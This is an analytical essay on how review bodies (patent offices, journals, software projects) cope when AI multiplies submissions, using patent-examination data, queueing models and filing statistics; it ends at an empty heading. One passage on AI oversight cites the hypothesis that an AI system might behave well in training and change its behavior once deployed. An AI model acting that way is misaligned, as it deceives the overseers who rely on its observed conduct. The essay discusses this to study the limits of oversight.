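# Human review when AI generates more submissions than reviewers can evaluate

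## What reviewers decide, and what happens when they run out of time

Human review means that an accountable person checks a piece of work before it takes effect. Patent offices, scientific journals, courts and software projects rely on it. It works as long as reviewers have enough time to check what they receive. Generative AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to write a patent application, a paper or a bug report, but the effort needed to check one has not fallen as much.

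Reviewers were short of time before AI began generating submissions. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025), a study of the US Patent and Trademark Office by the audit agency of Congress, draws on six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected patent examiners. One examiner said that after a first rejection, some applicants submit an entirely new set of claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent would cover. The examiner then has 4 hours to review something close to a new application. "I can't reexamine the entire thing in 4 hours," the examiner said. Extra time is hard to get (another examiner called asking for it "a cardinal sin"), and people in all six groups described working unpaid to keep up. Examiners suspect that some applicants deliberately submit new claims this way to force a grant. Patent office officials said instead that applicants often do not know at filing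 whether an invention will sell, and spend money on careful claims only once they do.

A *submission* is any item that someone hands in for a decision, such as a patent application, a manuscript or a code change. The *reviewer* is the person responsible for that decision, even if tools help make it. A *false acceptance* is a submission that passes although it fails the standard, such as an invalid patent that the office grants. A *false rejection* is a sound submission that the reviewer turns away. Rejected applicants know at once and have good reason to contest the decision. A false acceptance draws no immediate complaint, and the firm that ends up paying to license an invalid patent may not learn of the error for years.

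Patent decisions are also less binary than these terms suggest. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Empirical Scholarship on the Prosecution Process at the PTO*, point out that examiners spend much of their effort getting applicants to narrow their claims. A patent on a real invention can still be partly a false acceptance if it covers more than the inventor contributed.

### The default rule

Any review process needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer has not established a reason to reject a submission. In US patent law, the submission succeeds. *In Re Hans Oetiker* (1992), a ruling by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, sets out the procedure. The examiner must first present a *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence and argument to justify a rejection if the applicant doesn't answer it. If the examiner doesn't do this, the applicant is entitled to the patent.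 Otherwise, the applicant must respond, and the office then decides on the balance of the evidence in the whole record. One judge wrote in a concurring opinion that the applicant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The case shows how much a rejection can demand. Oetiker had improved a metal hose clamp by adding a hook that held it together before assembly. The examiner called this obvious in light of two patents, Oetiker's own earlier one on a clamp and another on a plastic hook-and-eye fastener for clothes, because garments commonly use hooks. The court saw no reason why someone with a clamp problem would look to the garment trade for a solution, and it reversed the rejection. The examiner had searched, found two documents and written an argument, and this was still not enough. An examiner who grants a patent doesn't have to write a comparable argument.

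Examiners who are short of time therefore tend to grant patents. Frakes and Wasserman (2014) hypothesized this in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* and found higher grant rates where examiners had fewer hours. But a hurried examiner can also write a bad rejection, as Oetiker learned, and the applicant then has to spend money and time to undo it.

At a selective journal, by contrast, no author is entitled to publication, and an editor with more manuscripts than space needs some support for a paper before accepting it. If the referees are too busy to reply, or reply without enthusiasm, the paper usually goes back to its author or waits. Many software projects work similarly, since a proposed change stays out until a maintainer merges it. In both settings, a shortage of reviewers should mainly cause delays and false rejections.

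However, that protection seems to apply only to a paper as a whole. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by two computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. The referees presumably judged each paper worth accepting without looking up its references, so the invented ones went through, much as an unchallenged patent claim does.

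### How a patent examiner spends the time

The main parts of a patent application are the specification, which describes the invention and how to make it, and the claims, which define what the applicant would own. Applicants must also disclose the relevant prior art they know of (earlier patents, articles and anything else that was public before the filing date), but they do not have to search for more. The application goes to an art unit, a group of eight to fifteen examiners who work in one technical field, and a supervisor there assigns it to one of them.

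An examiner can object without a search if the claims cover something the law excludes, such as an abstract idea, if the invention has no use, or if the description is too thin. The remaining grounds, novelty and obviousness, require a search for what the public already had. This search takes 40 to 50 percent of the examiner's time, according to GAO.

Novelty is easier to judge than obviousness. A claim isn't novel if a single earlier document discloses all of it, so the examiner can compare the claim with one document at a time. To reject a claim as obvious, the examiner starts from a document that covers part of the invention, looks for others that supply the rest, and then has to explain why a person of ordinary skill in the field would have thought to combine them. A hundred relevant documents allow a hundred comparisons for novelty, but they form 4,950 pairs, and some obviousness arguments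 need three or more documents. Examiners don't try every combination, so they have to judge which ones are worth arguing.

Obviousness is also the objection that examiners raise most often. In Frakes and Wasserman's data, 72 percent of applications drew at least one obviousness rejection, compared with 56 percent for lack of novelty and 36 percent for inadequate disclosure. If a shortage of time makes examiners cut back first on checking for obviousness, because it is the slowest check, it affects their most common ground for rejection.

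The examiner sets out the result in a *first office action*, a letter that accepts or rejects the claims and gives reasons. The applicant can dispute the reasons or amend the claims. After reading the reply, the examiner either allows the patent or issues a final rejection. After a final rejection, the applicant can still appeal or restart the examination by filing a continuation or a request for continued examination. Frakes and Wasserman call this option to restart an oddity of the US system. Granting the patent is therefore the only reliable way for an examiner to end a dispute.

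The patent office sets the hours for each application in advance, according to the technology and the examiner's pay grade. The schedule in Frakes and Wasserman's 2014 paper gave an examiner at GS-7, a junior grade on the federal pay scale, 45.1 hours for an application in artificial intelligence and 19.7 hours for one in compound tools, a much simpler field. At GS-14, a senior grade, the allowances were 23.4 and 10.2 hours. Each promotion cut the allowance by roughly 10 to 15 percent, on the theory that experienced people work faster. In 2019 the office raised the allowances by about 9 percent on average. GAO put the average in 2025 at about 20 hours per application, in a process that can last several years.

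Examiners earn credits, called counts, for completing steps in a review. A first office action earns 1.25 counts and a later one at most 0.5, however much new material the applicant has submitted, so an examiner can have 4 hours to review a rewritten set of claims. Bonuses depend on output and timeliness, and GAO found no similar reward for quality. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, reports that the office now requires examiners to review more applications and has cut their training.

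### Work that is too hard and work that is too much

AI researchers discuss a related problem under the name *scalable oversight*, meaning methods meant to let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided. Each item may be too difficult for them to check, or there may be too many items. The literature uses the term for both cases, but its two standard definitions each emphasize a different one.

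The older definition is about limited time for evaluation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its owner understands what a clean office is and could judge the result well by inspecting it for a few hours, but does not have time to do this for each of the thousands of attempts from which the robot learns. Training therefore has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that learns from that signal may sweep the mess under the rug.

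Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, instead define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. In that case more time might not help, because a reviewer who cannot follow a proof on the first day may still be unable to follow it after a month.

Unlimited time would prevent some reviewer errors but not others. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of how developers train models on people's ratings, makes roughly this distinction. It classes mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable. People also judge difficult tasks poorly even with perfect information and extended time, and the survey classes that problem as fundamental.

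Under enough time pressure, easy material becomes as impossible to check as hard material. One of the two tasks in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues asked people questions about a short story of roughly 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The researchers wanted a task that people could not do alone, so they allowed only 5 minutes. Difficult items also add to the time pressure, because they take longer to review and leave less time for other items.

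Reviewers can receive more submissions than they have time to evaluate, even when they could judge each one correctly. Better methods for judging difficult work would not solve this problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, supposes that people acquire reliable ways to judge any single action by a very capable AI, and concludes that using them on every action would still cost too much. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, go further and argue that volume could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code. Those reports show that the volume is already high, but the claim that work too difficult for experts will come much later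 is a forecast, and the timing probably varies by field. Bodkin and colleagues also say they know of no literature on extending *human* oversight to large volumes of AI output, which is a good reason to look at institutions that have been short of reviewers for decades.

### Why patents, and where the comparison may fail

Patent examination has unusually good records. Frakes and Wasserman collected data on 1.4 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012, including each one's examiner, outcome and any grounds for rejection. They matched these applications to the job grades of about 9,000 examiners. An examiner's grade and the application's technology together determine how many hours the examiner is allotted to review it.

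How applications are assigned to examiners matters as much as size. If supervisors gave the weakest applications to the examiners with the most time, differences in grant rates would reflect the applications more than the hours. Former supervisors told the researchers that assignment within an art unit is generally random, and that exceptions depend on things like an examiner's backlog, not the merits of the invention. Their testimony is weaker evidence than a controlled lottery would provide, but few journals or software projects could offer even that. The hours in these data fell because the office promoted people, not because filings surged, so the data are evidence about the effect of less time per item, and only indirectly about the effect of more items.

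Patents also get tested again later. Many inventors apply in Europe too, where the patent office uses similar standards but spends considerably more on each review, so researchers treat a refusal there as a sign that the US patent was weak. GAO cites a study in which about 40 percent of patents litigated in US courts turned out to be invalid, though few patents reach court and those that do may not be typical. The US patent office's own figures show fewer problems. In fiscal year 2023, 84 percent of patents met all four of the statutory requirements it tracks. If the same share held for the roughly 365,000 patents it granted the next year, about 58,000 of them failed at least one requirement. These are all imperfect measures of validity, but most fields have no comparable way to check reviewers' decisions.

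The comparison with oversight of AI output is weaker because an AI agent may act before anyone reviews its work. An invention has no patent protection until the office grants it, so a late review delays the patent but does not let an unexamined one into force. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that agents already act too fast and too often for the legally responsible person to control, and that monitoring identifies problems without itself preventing them. The effect of a reviewer shortage depends largely on the agent's default rule. A shortage slows down an agent whose changes must wait for approval, as it would a journal, but lets errors through when the agent can proceed unless someone objects, and those errors take effect sooner than a bad patent would.

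Patent review and AI oversight also differ in how much harm the worst error can do. A wrongly granted patent does limited damage, and a court can cancel it later at some expense, so an average error rate describes the harm fairly well. For AI systems, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that limited oversight may be enough to prevent harm in the average case but still miss rare failures that cause significant harm. For example, an AI system might behave well throughout training, then change its behavior once it has compelling evidence that it is in use. Patent data cannot show how often reviewers would catch this kind of failure.

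The comparison may be too gloomy on another point, because some organizations can limit what they have to review, whereas the patent office has to deal with every application anyone files. Naito restricts the claim that submissions will exceed what reviewers can evaluate to fields where anyone can submit, errors have serious consequences, someone is answerable for them and no mechanical check can settle correctness. A hospital that uses AI to help its own staff with diagnoses does not fit, because it controls its caseload. A company that runs its own coding agents, unlike the patent office, can run fewer of them or give them work that a computer can verify.

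## The arithmetic of load, capacity and queues

An office that has to take every submission still has a fixed number of reviewer hours. Let V be the number of submissions it receives in a period, L the reviewer time one submission needs for a check to the required depth (the *per-item load*), and C the reviewer time available (the *capacity*). The office can check everything properly only if

V × L ≤ C

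Naito uses this inequality as a general model of human review. For example, 50 reviewers who work 40 hours a week supply 2,000 hours, enough for 1,000 submissions that need two hours each. If 1,250 arrive, the load is 2,500 hours, and *coverage*, which is capacity divided by load, falls to 0.8.

The office is then 500 hours short. It can let 250 submissions wait, decide 250 without review, or cut the review time for every submission from 2 hours to 1 hour 36 minutes. Most institutions probably do some of each. Unpaid overtime, which patent examiners described to GAO, raises C for a while, but people will do only a limited amount of it.

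L is the time a proper check would take, which can be more than the time the institution allows. The US patent office sets examiners' hours in advance, so the hours on its timesheets could match the hours allowed even if every application needed twice as much time. This makes coverage hard to measure, and a shortage may show up only in the backlog or in errors.

### Waiting

*Little's law*, a theorem of queueing theory, connects the size of a backlog to the length of the wait. Over a long period, the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. *Little’s Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* illustrates it with a supermarket that opens at 7 a.m. and closes at 11 p.m. If 1,600 customers come in during those 16 hours and each stays for half an hour, they spend a total of 800 hours in the store. On average, then, 50 people are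 inside. Multiplying 100 arrivals an hour by half an hour gives the same number. The order in which customers are served doesn't matter, because the proof only adds up the same customer-hours in two ways.

Little's law also holds for the waiting line alone, as *Some Important Relationships in Queueing Theory* shows, so it applies to patent backlogs. The US patent office had 788,229 unexamined applications at the end of fiscal year 2025 and received about 475,233 new ones during the year (USPTO, 2026). Dividing the backlog by the filings gives an expected wait of just under 20 months. In February 2026, the office's reported average time to a first office action was 22.2 months. The two figures should differ somewhat, because Little's law describes long-run averages and the backlog had been shrinking from a record of almost 838,000 in January 2025.

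Predicting the wait from capacity also requires assuming how work arrives. The simplest model has a single reviewer, submissions that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around an average. If the reviewer can finish μ items a day and λ arrive, an item spends an average of 1/(μ − λ) days in the system, including its review. With a capacity of 10 items a day, that is half a day when 8 arrive, 2 days when 9.5 arrive and 10 days when 9.9 arrive. Increasing arrivals from 8 to 9.9 a day, a rise of less than a quarter, makes the average time 20 times as long.

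The wait grows this fast because the reviewer cannot save idle hours from slow days for use on busy ones. A reviewer who is busy 99 percent of the time has almost no spare hours to clear the backlog from a busy day. At 10 or more arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog never settles at a stable level.

Backlogs also outlast the surge that caused them. If 11 items a day reach a reviewer who can handle 10, about 250 pile up over a year of 250 working days. If arrivals then drop to 9.5 a day, the pile shrinks by only half an item a day and takes about two years to clear. This accumulation explains the patent office's wait better than the single-reviewer formula does, since random slow days matter little to an office with thousands of examiners. The USPTO announced in April 2026 that its first office actions had exceeded new filings within a fiscal year for the first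 time in nearly a decade.

### Skipping items or reviewing them faster

Waiting at least leaves the quality of each review intact. To see what the alternatives do to quality, let p be the share of submissions that are defective and d the chance that a reviewer detects a defect. The number of missed errors is then

V × p × (1 − d)

A hypothetical office receives 1,000 submissions, of which 5 percent are defective. Its reviewers detect 80 percent of the defective ones, so they catch 40 and miss 10. The next year 2,000 submissions arrive, with the same share of defects and the same reviewer hours. Each submission gets half as much time, and detection drops to 50 percent. Reviewers now miss 50 of the 100 defective submissions, so doubling the volume has increased the number missed fivefold.

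The office might not notice, because it caught 40 errors in the first year and 50 in the second, which could look like an improvement. Naito points out that an institution can respond only to the errors it observes, and the number of those is V × p × d.

The office could also have kept giving full reviews to half of the submissions. The result would then depend on what it did with the other half.

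| What the office does with the 2,000 submissions | Defective items accepted | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews all of them in half the time | 50 | Possibly more false rejections |
| Reviews 1,000 fully and accepts the rest | 60 | None at once |
| Reviews 1,000 fully and rejects the rest | 10 | About 950 sound submissions rejected unread |
| Reviews 1,000 fully and holds the rest | 10 so far | Backlog grows by 1,000 |

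In this example, hurried review works better than accepting half of the submissions unread, but only because the detection rate fell by less than half. If the rate had fallen below 40 percent, the office would have done better to review 1,000 submissions properly and accept the rest unread. How quickly detection falls as time gets short has to be measured, and it could differ a lot between tasks such as checking a reference and judging whether an invention was obvious.

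Rejecting some submissions unread may improve the quality of what a journal accepts. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models a journal whose review scores become noisier as it sends out more papers, because each paper gets less time and the referees are less qualified. Rejecting some papers by lottery before review makes the scores of the rest more reliable. If noise rises steeply enough with volume, the journal publishes better papers, even though the lottery rejects some good ones.

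Better AI could also reduce p, the share of defective submissions. Naito gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications with half the error rate. If reviewers detect the same share of errors as before, harmful approvals still rise by half. Reviewers may detect a smaller share, since they have three times as much to read.

### Compound growth against linear capacity

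Naito's main result concerns what happens over several years. Suppose that load grows by a fixed percentage g each year, while capacity grows by a fixed amount, equal to a share a of its starting level. This might describe an office that hires the same number of people every year. Let s be the ratio of capacity to load at the start, with s greater than 1, so that the office begins with time to spare. Load catches up with capacity at the time t when

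(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + at)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

t = [ln s + ln(1 + at)] / ln(1 + g)

Naito's Proposition 1 states that load overtakes capacity exactly once, at a finite time, for any positive g and however large s and a are. On a logarithmic scale, load rises in a straight line. Capacity starts higher, but its curve keeps flattening because each year's hiring adds a smaller percentage to a larger workforce. The line must therefore eventually cross the curve and then stay above it.

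If load grows by 30 percent a year, an office that starts with twice the capacity it needs and never hires anyone is overloaded after 2.6 years. If it adds 10 percent of its original workforce every year, it is overloaded after 3.9 years.

Review load depends on the number of submissions and the work each one requires. If submissions rise by 20 percent a year and the time needed to check each one rises by 10 percent a year, load grows by 32 percent a year. Naito expects the work per submission to rise because a reviewer who does not know where a statement came from must first work out whether it is a measurement, an inference or an opinion. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

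Naito then separates measures that change the *level* of load or capacity from measures that change the *growth rate* of load. Hiring, better tools and a one-off cut in submissions all change the level. If load grows 30 percent a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity delays overload by 2.6 years, the time load takes to double. Even a permanent 95 percent cut in load delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth of load multiplies the time left before overload. Cutting the rate from 30 to 15 percent makes that time 1.9 times as long, and if growth stops, an office with spare capacity never becomes overloaded. Naito therefore proposes limits on what enters review, including a cap on submissions per person, although such a cap does not stop submissions from getting longer.

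This argument supports growth-rate measures only for institutions with plenty of spare capacity. The following times assume that load grows at 30 percent and capacity is otherwise fixed.

| Capacity at the start | Time to overload | After doubling capacity | After halving the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times the load | 7.9 years | 10.6 years | 14.9 years |
| 2 times the load | 2.6 years | 5.3 years | 5.0 years |
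| 1.1 times the load | 4 months | 3.0 years | 8 months |

Naito's simulations start with institutions that use between 10 and 50 percent of their capacity. The patent office, with more than 700,000 applications waiting, is far above that range. An office in its position first needs more capacity or less load to clear its backlog. Slower growth in load would then help it keep up.

### When authors respond to weaker review

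The missed-error formula treats the share of defective submissions as given. But people who know reviewers are overloaded may put less work into getting things right. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models this response.

They start with *verification pressure*, which is the rate at which claims arrive multiplied by the effort needed to check one, divided by the amount of checking the field can do. This is the inverse of coverage. The effort measure accounts for how decisive the evidence is. Checking a proof may take months but settle the matter, whereas a simulation is easy to run but may settle very little. If pressure is at or below 1, reviewers verify every paper. Above that, the probability q that they verify a given paper is 1 divided by the pressure, so it is one half when claims need twice as much checking as the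 field can provide.

A verified paper gets a score equal to its true value. Otherwise reviewers go by appearances, such as technical-looking prose or a small gain on a benchmark, and the score includes an error. You and colleagues judge a journal or conference by the correlation between its scores and the papers' true value, which they derive as

correlation = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²r)

Here r is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of true value. It rises as a field matures and the real differences between papers shrink. When q is one half and r is 5, the correlation is 0.67.

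This formula probably overstates the correlation. It gives every paper a blend of a verified and an unverified score, but in the accompanying description reviewers verify only some papers. If each paper is either verified or not, (1 − q)² should be (1 − q), and the correlation in the example drops to 0.53.

The collapse comes from a separate model of authors' effort. An author puts a share e of their effort into work that would survive a check and the rest into appearances, to maximize

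f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

The function f is the return on real work, which diminishes as the author does more of it, and γ is how well appearances pay when nobody checks. The author shifts effort toward appearances until a little more real work would earn just as much. If even the first bit of real work earns less than appearances do, the author does none at all. This is the collapse condition:

(1 − q)γ ≥ f′(0)

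where f′(0) is the return on that first bit. If it is 1 and γ is 2, for instance, authors give up on real work once reviewers verify half of the papers or fewer.

The noise ratio r does not appear in the condition, so You and colleagues conclude that a prestigious conference whose scores still look reliable could already be past the threshold. They also argue that training AI to imitate reviewers' scores would make things worse, because it would produce more scores without more verification. They want AI to rerun code and test claims instead, which would raise q.

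You and colleagues call collapse a "mathematical inevitability" if AI keeps multiplying claims while the capacity to check them stays fixed. Their model supports this only if it also assumes γ ≥ f′(0), which is what the condition for collapse becomes as q approaches zero. If γ were 0.8 in the example above, authors would still do some real work even if nobody ever checked it. You and colleagues expect AI to raise γ by making papers easier to polish, but they leave out any increase in the return on real work, even though a tool that helps with polishing can often help with the research too.

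A complete collapse also requires the first bit of real work to have a finite return. If returns followed a square-root curve, which is infinitely steep at zero, effort would shrink as checks became rarer but never disappear. The two parts of the model are also unconnected, because the correlation formula treats the papers' true values as fixed even when their authors have stopped doing real work. Effort seems more likely to decline gradually than to stop suddenly.

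### How far to trust the models

Nobody has fitted either model to data. Naito calls the load constraint "an uncalibrated hypothesis", and most of the growth rates in his simulations are assumptions. You et al. suggest estimating the quantities in their model from submission counts, reviewers' hours and reruns of published experiments. They say a field whose scores stay closely tied to the truth for years, despite heavy verification pressure and noise, would count against their model. The models can show the direction of a change's effect, but the dates they produce depend on the assumed growth rate.

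Growth of 30 percent a year can't last long. At that rate, the US patent office would receive about 90 million applications annually after 20 years. If load doubles and then levels off, doubling capacity solves the problem for good. Filings at the office rose by 2 percent in fiscal year 2025, and at that rate doubling capacity would delay the problem by 35 years. Proposition 1 is still true at 2 percent, but a patent office manager could reasonably ignore it.

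The number of submissions also depends on the quality of review, which Naito's model leaves out. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) considers authors deciding whether to submit to an elite journal. If publication there is worth five times the cost of submitting, a 20 percent chance of acceptance is enough. When overworked reviewers become less accurate, more authors with weaker papers think they have that chance, and their submissions add to the reviewers' workload. A temporary surge in submissions can therefore keep review worse for some time after the surge ends.

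Despite this feedback, submissions in the model eventually level off, because the journal accepts a fixed number of papers and submitting still has a cost. The result is an equilibrium with more submissions and less accurate review. Reward and cost matter only through their ratio, so if AI lowers the cost of submitting, the load rises just as it would if publication became more valuable.

In science, new authors can also become reviewers, so review capacity can grow with the number of authors. *Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation of academic research with language models, compared growth in the number of researchers with repeated resubmission of rejected papers. With growth in researchers, each active reviewer had 2.07 reviews in year 10, compared with 2.25 in the baseline. Resubmission alone raised this to 6.64. The exact numbers mean little outside the simulation, but the comparison suggests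 that extra submissions per person, which AI produces, strain review much more than extra people do. Patent offices don't get the partial relief that journals get from new reviewers, because applicants don't examine one another's applications.

If capacity also compounds, load overtakes it only if load grows faster. Suppose an office starts with twice the capacity it needs, and load grows by 30 percent a year. If capacity grows by 20 percent a year, load exceeds it after 8.7 years, compared with 2.6 years if capacity is fixed. The number of human reviewers is unlikely to grow that quickly, but the number of AI reviewers could. Naito objects that whoever is responsible for the decision would then have to check the AI's checks, which takes human time. This objection is good if the person must check every one, but much weaker if a sample is enough.

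Volunteer reviewers may also withdraw. In the model in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), strong researchers distinguish themselves by attempting broader projects, which weaker researchers find hard to imitate. AI makes imitation easier. The editor can demand still broader projects, which take longer to review, or stop trying to tell the two groups apart. Either way, an hour of reviewing eventually establishes less knowledge, and reviewers who care about that offer fewer hours.

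Achim cites data from a large submission system in which the share of review invitations accepted fell from 43 percent in 2018 to 22 percent in 2024, while the number of invitations more than doubled. If both figures cover the same years, people agreed to about as many reviews as before, or slightly more.

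## How far AI has raised the number of submissions

The examples above mostly assumed that load grows by 30 percent a year. Some kinds of submission have recently grown faster than that, while others have barely grown. AI's share of any increase is also hard to measure, because patent offices and journals rarely know what software an applicant used. Researchers have to infer AI's effect from the timing of the increase, the kind of people submitting or the style of the text.

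Applicants worldwide filed a record 3.9 million patent applications in 2025, 6 percent more than in 2024. The figure comes from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), as reported in *2025年世界の特許出願件数が過去最多 中国が他を大きくリードし1位* (2026) by 人民網日本語版, the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online. A single month in Japan accounts for roughly a quarter of the increase of about 220,000 applications.

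### Japan's December surge

The Japan Patent Office (JPO) received 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, according to its *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026). The table below uses slightly revised figures from JPO's *特許出願等統計速報* (2026), which also covers the months after the surge. The table includes requests for examination because JPO examines an application only on request.

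| Month | Patent applications | Change from a year earlier | Requests for examination | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 26,281 | −0.9% | 19,247 | +1.9% |
| November 2025 | 30,507 | +35.6% | 16,579 | −12.2% |
| December 2025 | 82,197 | +168.9% | 18,481 | −1.4% |
| January 2026 | 20,776 | −2.8% | 17,862 | −6.0% |
| February 2026 | 22,505 | +2.2% | 19,235 | +1.4% |
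| March 2026 | 34,437 | +1.0% | 20,431 | −4.5% |

The surge lasted one month, or two if November counts. JPO (2026) recorded 358,317 applications in 2025, up 17 percent from 306,855 in 2024. December accounts for the whole increase. The office received about 51,600 more applications that month than in December 2024, while it received about 276,000 in the other eleven months of each year.

Naito notes that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The law firm Jones Day calls the surge unusual in *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026) but offers no cause. If AI had made drafting easier for Japanese applicants in general, filings should have stayed high in January, but they fell below the previous year's level. A one-month spike looks more like a few applicants, or even one, filing a very large batch. They may well have used AI, since drafting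 50,000 applications by hand would take an enormous amount of work, but the filing counts don't show whether they did.

Applications from abroad rose only from 69,686 to 70,735 over the year, according to the EU-Japan Centre, so applicants based in Japan account for 98 percent of the annual increase. Patent offices normally keep a new application secret for 18 months, so most of December's applications, including the applicants' names, should become public around June 2027.

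SoftBank, the Japanese technology and investment group, may well have used AI to file more patent applications. Sonoda & Kobayashi (2026), a law firm in Tokyo, counted 252 published SoftBank applications in 2023, 10,600 in 2025, and 18,315 in 2026 by August. For comparison, Toyota was Japan's largest applicant in 2024, with 5,825.

However, because of the 18-month delay, these publications mostly reflect applications that SoftBank first filed between mid-2023 and early 2025. They show that it was already filing on a huge scale well before the surge, but not what it filed in December 2025. To account for the whole excess, SoftBank would have had to file almost five times as many applications in one month as were published under its name in all of 2025. The law firm describes a SoftBank contest from August to October 2025 in which students submitted ideas developed with generative AI and gave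 up the rights to them. The firm expects the contest to lead to more SoftBank applications, but it does not connect the company to the December surge.

The evidence that AI wrote SoftBank's earlier applications is also indirect. Sonoda & Kobayashi suggest that the increase may be linked to the company's investments in AI, and report that about 88 percent of the applications published in 2025 and 2026 fall into a class for business, financial and administrative software. 박 (2026), an adjunct professor at Dongguk University in South Korea, goes further in the newspaper column *소프트뱅크의 특허 폭탄, AI 시대 새로운 전쟁이 시작됐다*, treating SoftBank as an example of mass production by AI, but gives no evidence of how the company drafted its applications. 박 also makes the plausible guess that many of them are defensive, filed mainly to stop others from patenting the same ideas.

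The number of patents about AI doesn't show how many patents were written by AI. WIPO reports that the number of newly published inventions in generative AI rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to more than 37,800 in 2025, and ranks SoftBank first among the applicants. These figures measure interest in the subject. They can include applications written without AI, and they leave out AI-drafted applications for unrelated inventions, such as a hose clamp.

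### Individual applicants in Australia

The Australian evidence for an effect of AI is stronger, although the numbers are much smaller. Applicants there can start with a *provisional application*, a description of the invention that secures an early filing date. Nobody examines it, and it lapses after a year unless the applicant files a full application. Provisional applications filed without a patent attorney rose by 193 percent in 2025, according to Mark Summerfield's blog post *Patent Filing Trends in 2025 Show Impact of AI* (Patentology, 2026). The number filed by attorneys declined slightly but stayed well within its usual range.

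This difference makes some other explanations unlikely. A boom in inventing would presumably have brought attorneys more work too. If existing clients had switched from attorneys to chatbots, attorneys would have filed noticeably fewer applications. Instead, people who had never used the patent system began to use it, and a tool that drafts applications makes the most difference to them. Summerfield has no direct record of who used AI, but thinks the inference needs little speculation.

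Nuwey Pty Ltd, a company registered on December 12, filed more Australian provisional applications that year than any other applicant. It filed 158 before the end of the month, about eight a day, and named the same person as inventor on every one. The University of Sydney filed 45 in the whole year. In New Zealand, provisional applications rose from 416 to 745.

Full applications fell by 0.4 percent in Australia and by 4.4 percent in New Zealand. People who filed a provisional application in 2025 had up to a year to decide whether to file a full one, so much of any effect on examiners would come in 2026. Summerfield expects many of them to discover that their AI-written drafts are inadequate. Some may then give up, and others may take their drafts to an attorney.

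South Korea may be seeing something similar. 박 has heard that many more individuals there are using AI to file without an attorney this year, but gives no figures.

### The apparent fall in the United States

US patent applications fell by 9 percent in 2025, to their lowest level since 2019, according to IFI CLAIMS's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026). But the patent office's count of new filings rose by 2 percent in the fiscal year ending in September 2025.

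The two figures probably measure different things. IFI CLAIMS, a company that compiles patent data, may have counted applications when they became public. In that case, its 2025 figure mostly reflects decisions to file between mid-2023 and mid-2024, which is too early to tell us much about the effect of current AI models. The 2 percent rise is more recent, and suggests that AI had not yet caused a surge in the applications that US examiners have to read. Neither figure would necessarily show a surge in provisional applications like Australia's, because the US office doesn't publish those on their own.

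### Research papers

An analysis of more than two million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, compared researchers who use AI with those who don't. Authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7 to 89.3 percent, depending on their field and background. Naito cites this as evidence that AI raises the volume of submissions.

The authors chose whether to adopt AI, though, which makes its effect harder to measure. Someone with three half-finished papers has more reason to try a writing tool than someone with none, and would probably have posted more papers anyway. The percentages also apply only to adopters. If 40 percent of authors adopted AI and each produced 50 percent more papers, the total number of papers would rise by 20 percent.

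The gain from adoption is also mostly one-off. Output grows as more authors start using AI, but once nearly everyone uses it, output keeps growing only if the tools improve or new authors arrive. In the terms of Naito's model, a single round of adoption raises the level of load but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. The tools have kept improving so far, so the effect could be repeated several times, but we can't tell from the preprint study how often.

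Submissions to arXiv, the largest preprint server in fields such as physics and computer science, have grown more than these estimates suggest. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly double the monthly number two years earlier, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), which announced a monthly limit for each submitter. Even if every author had started using AI during those two years and increased their output by the full 89.3 percent, submissions would not quite have doubled. Either AI now raises output by more than it did in the preprint study, or other causes contributed.

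AI and an older growth trend have probably both increased submissions to arXiv. AI models have become much better at research, and arXiv presented its limit as a response to AI. But Naito points out that the number of published articles was already growing faster than the number of active researchers before generative AI became common. Some of arXiv's growth would therefore have happened without AI, and nobody has measured how much.

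### Software

The leading AI companies report that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code. This is the best-known figure for software, but it doesn't measure how much more code there is to review. The total has at least quadrupled if these companies' engineers still write as much code by hand as they used to, but it hasn't changed if AI has only replaced code that people would otherwise have written. The actual increase is presumably somewhere in between.

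Lines of code are also a poor measure of how many changes are waiting for approval, since a programmer can submit the same work as one large change or twenty small ones. And the companies' figures are weak evidence about open-source projects, where the people who submit changes and bug reports are often strangers to the maintainers.

### From submissions to load

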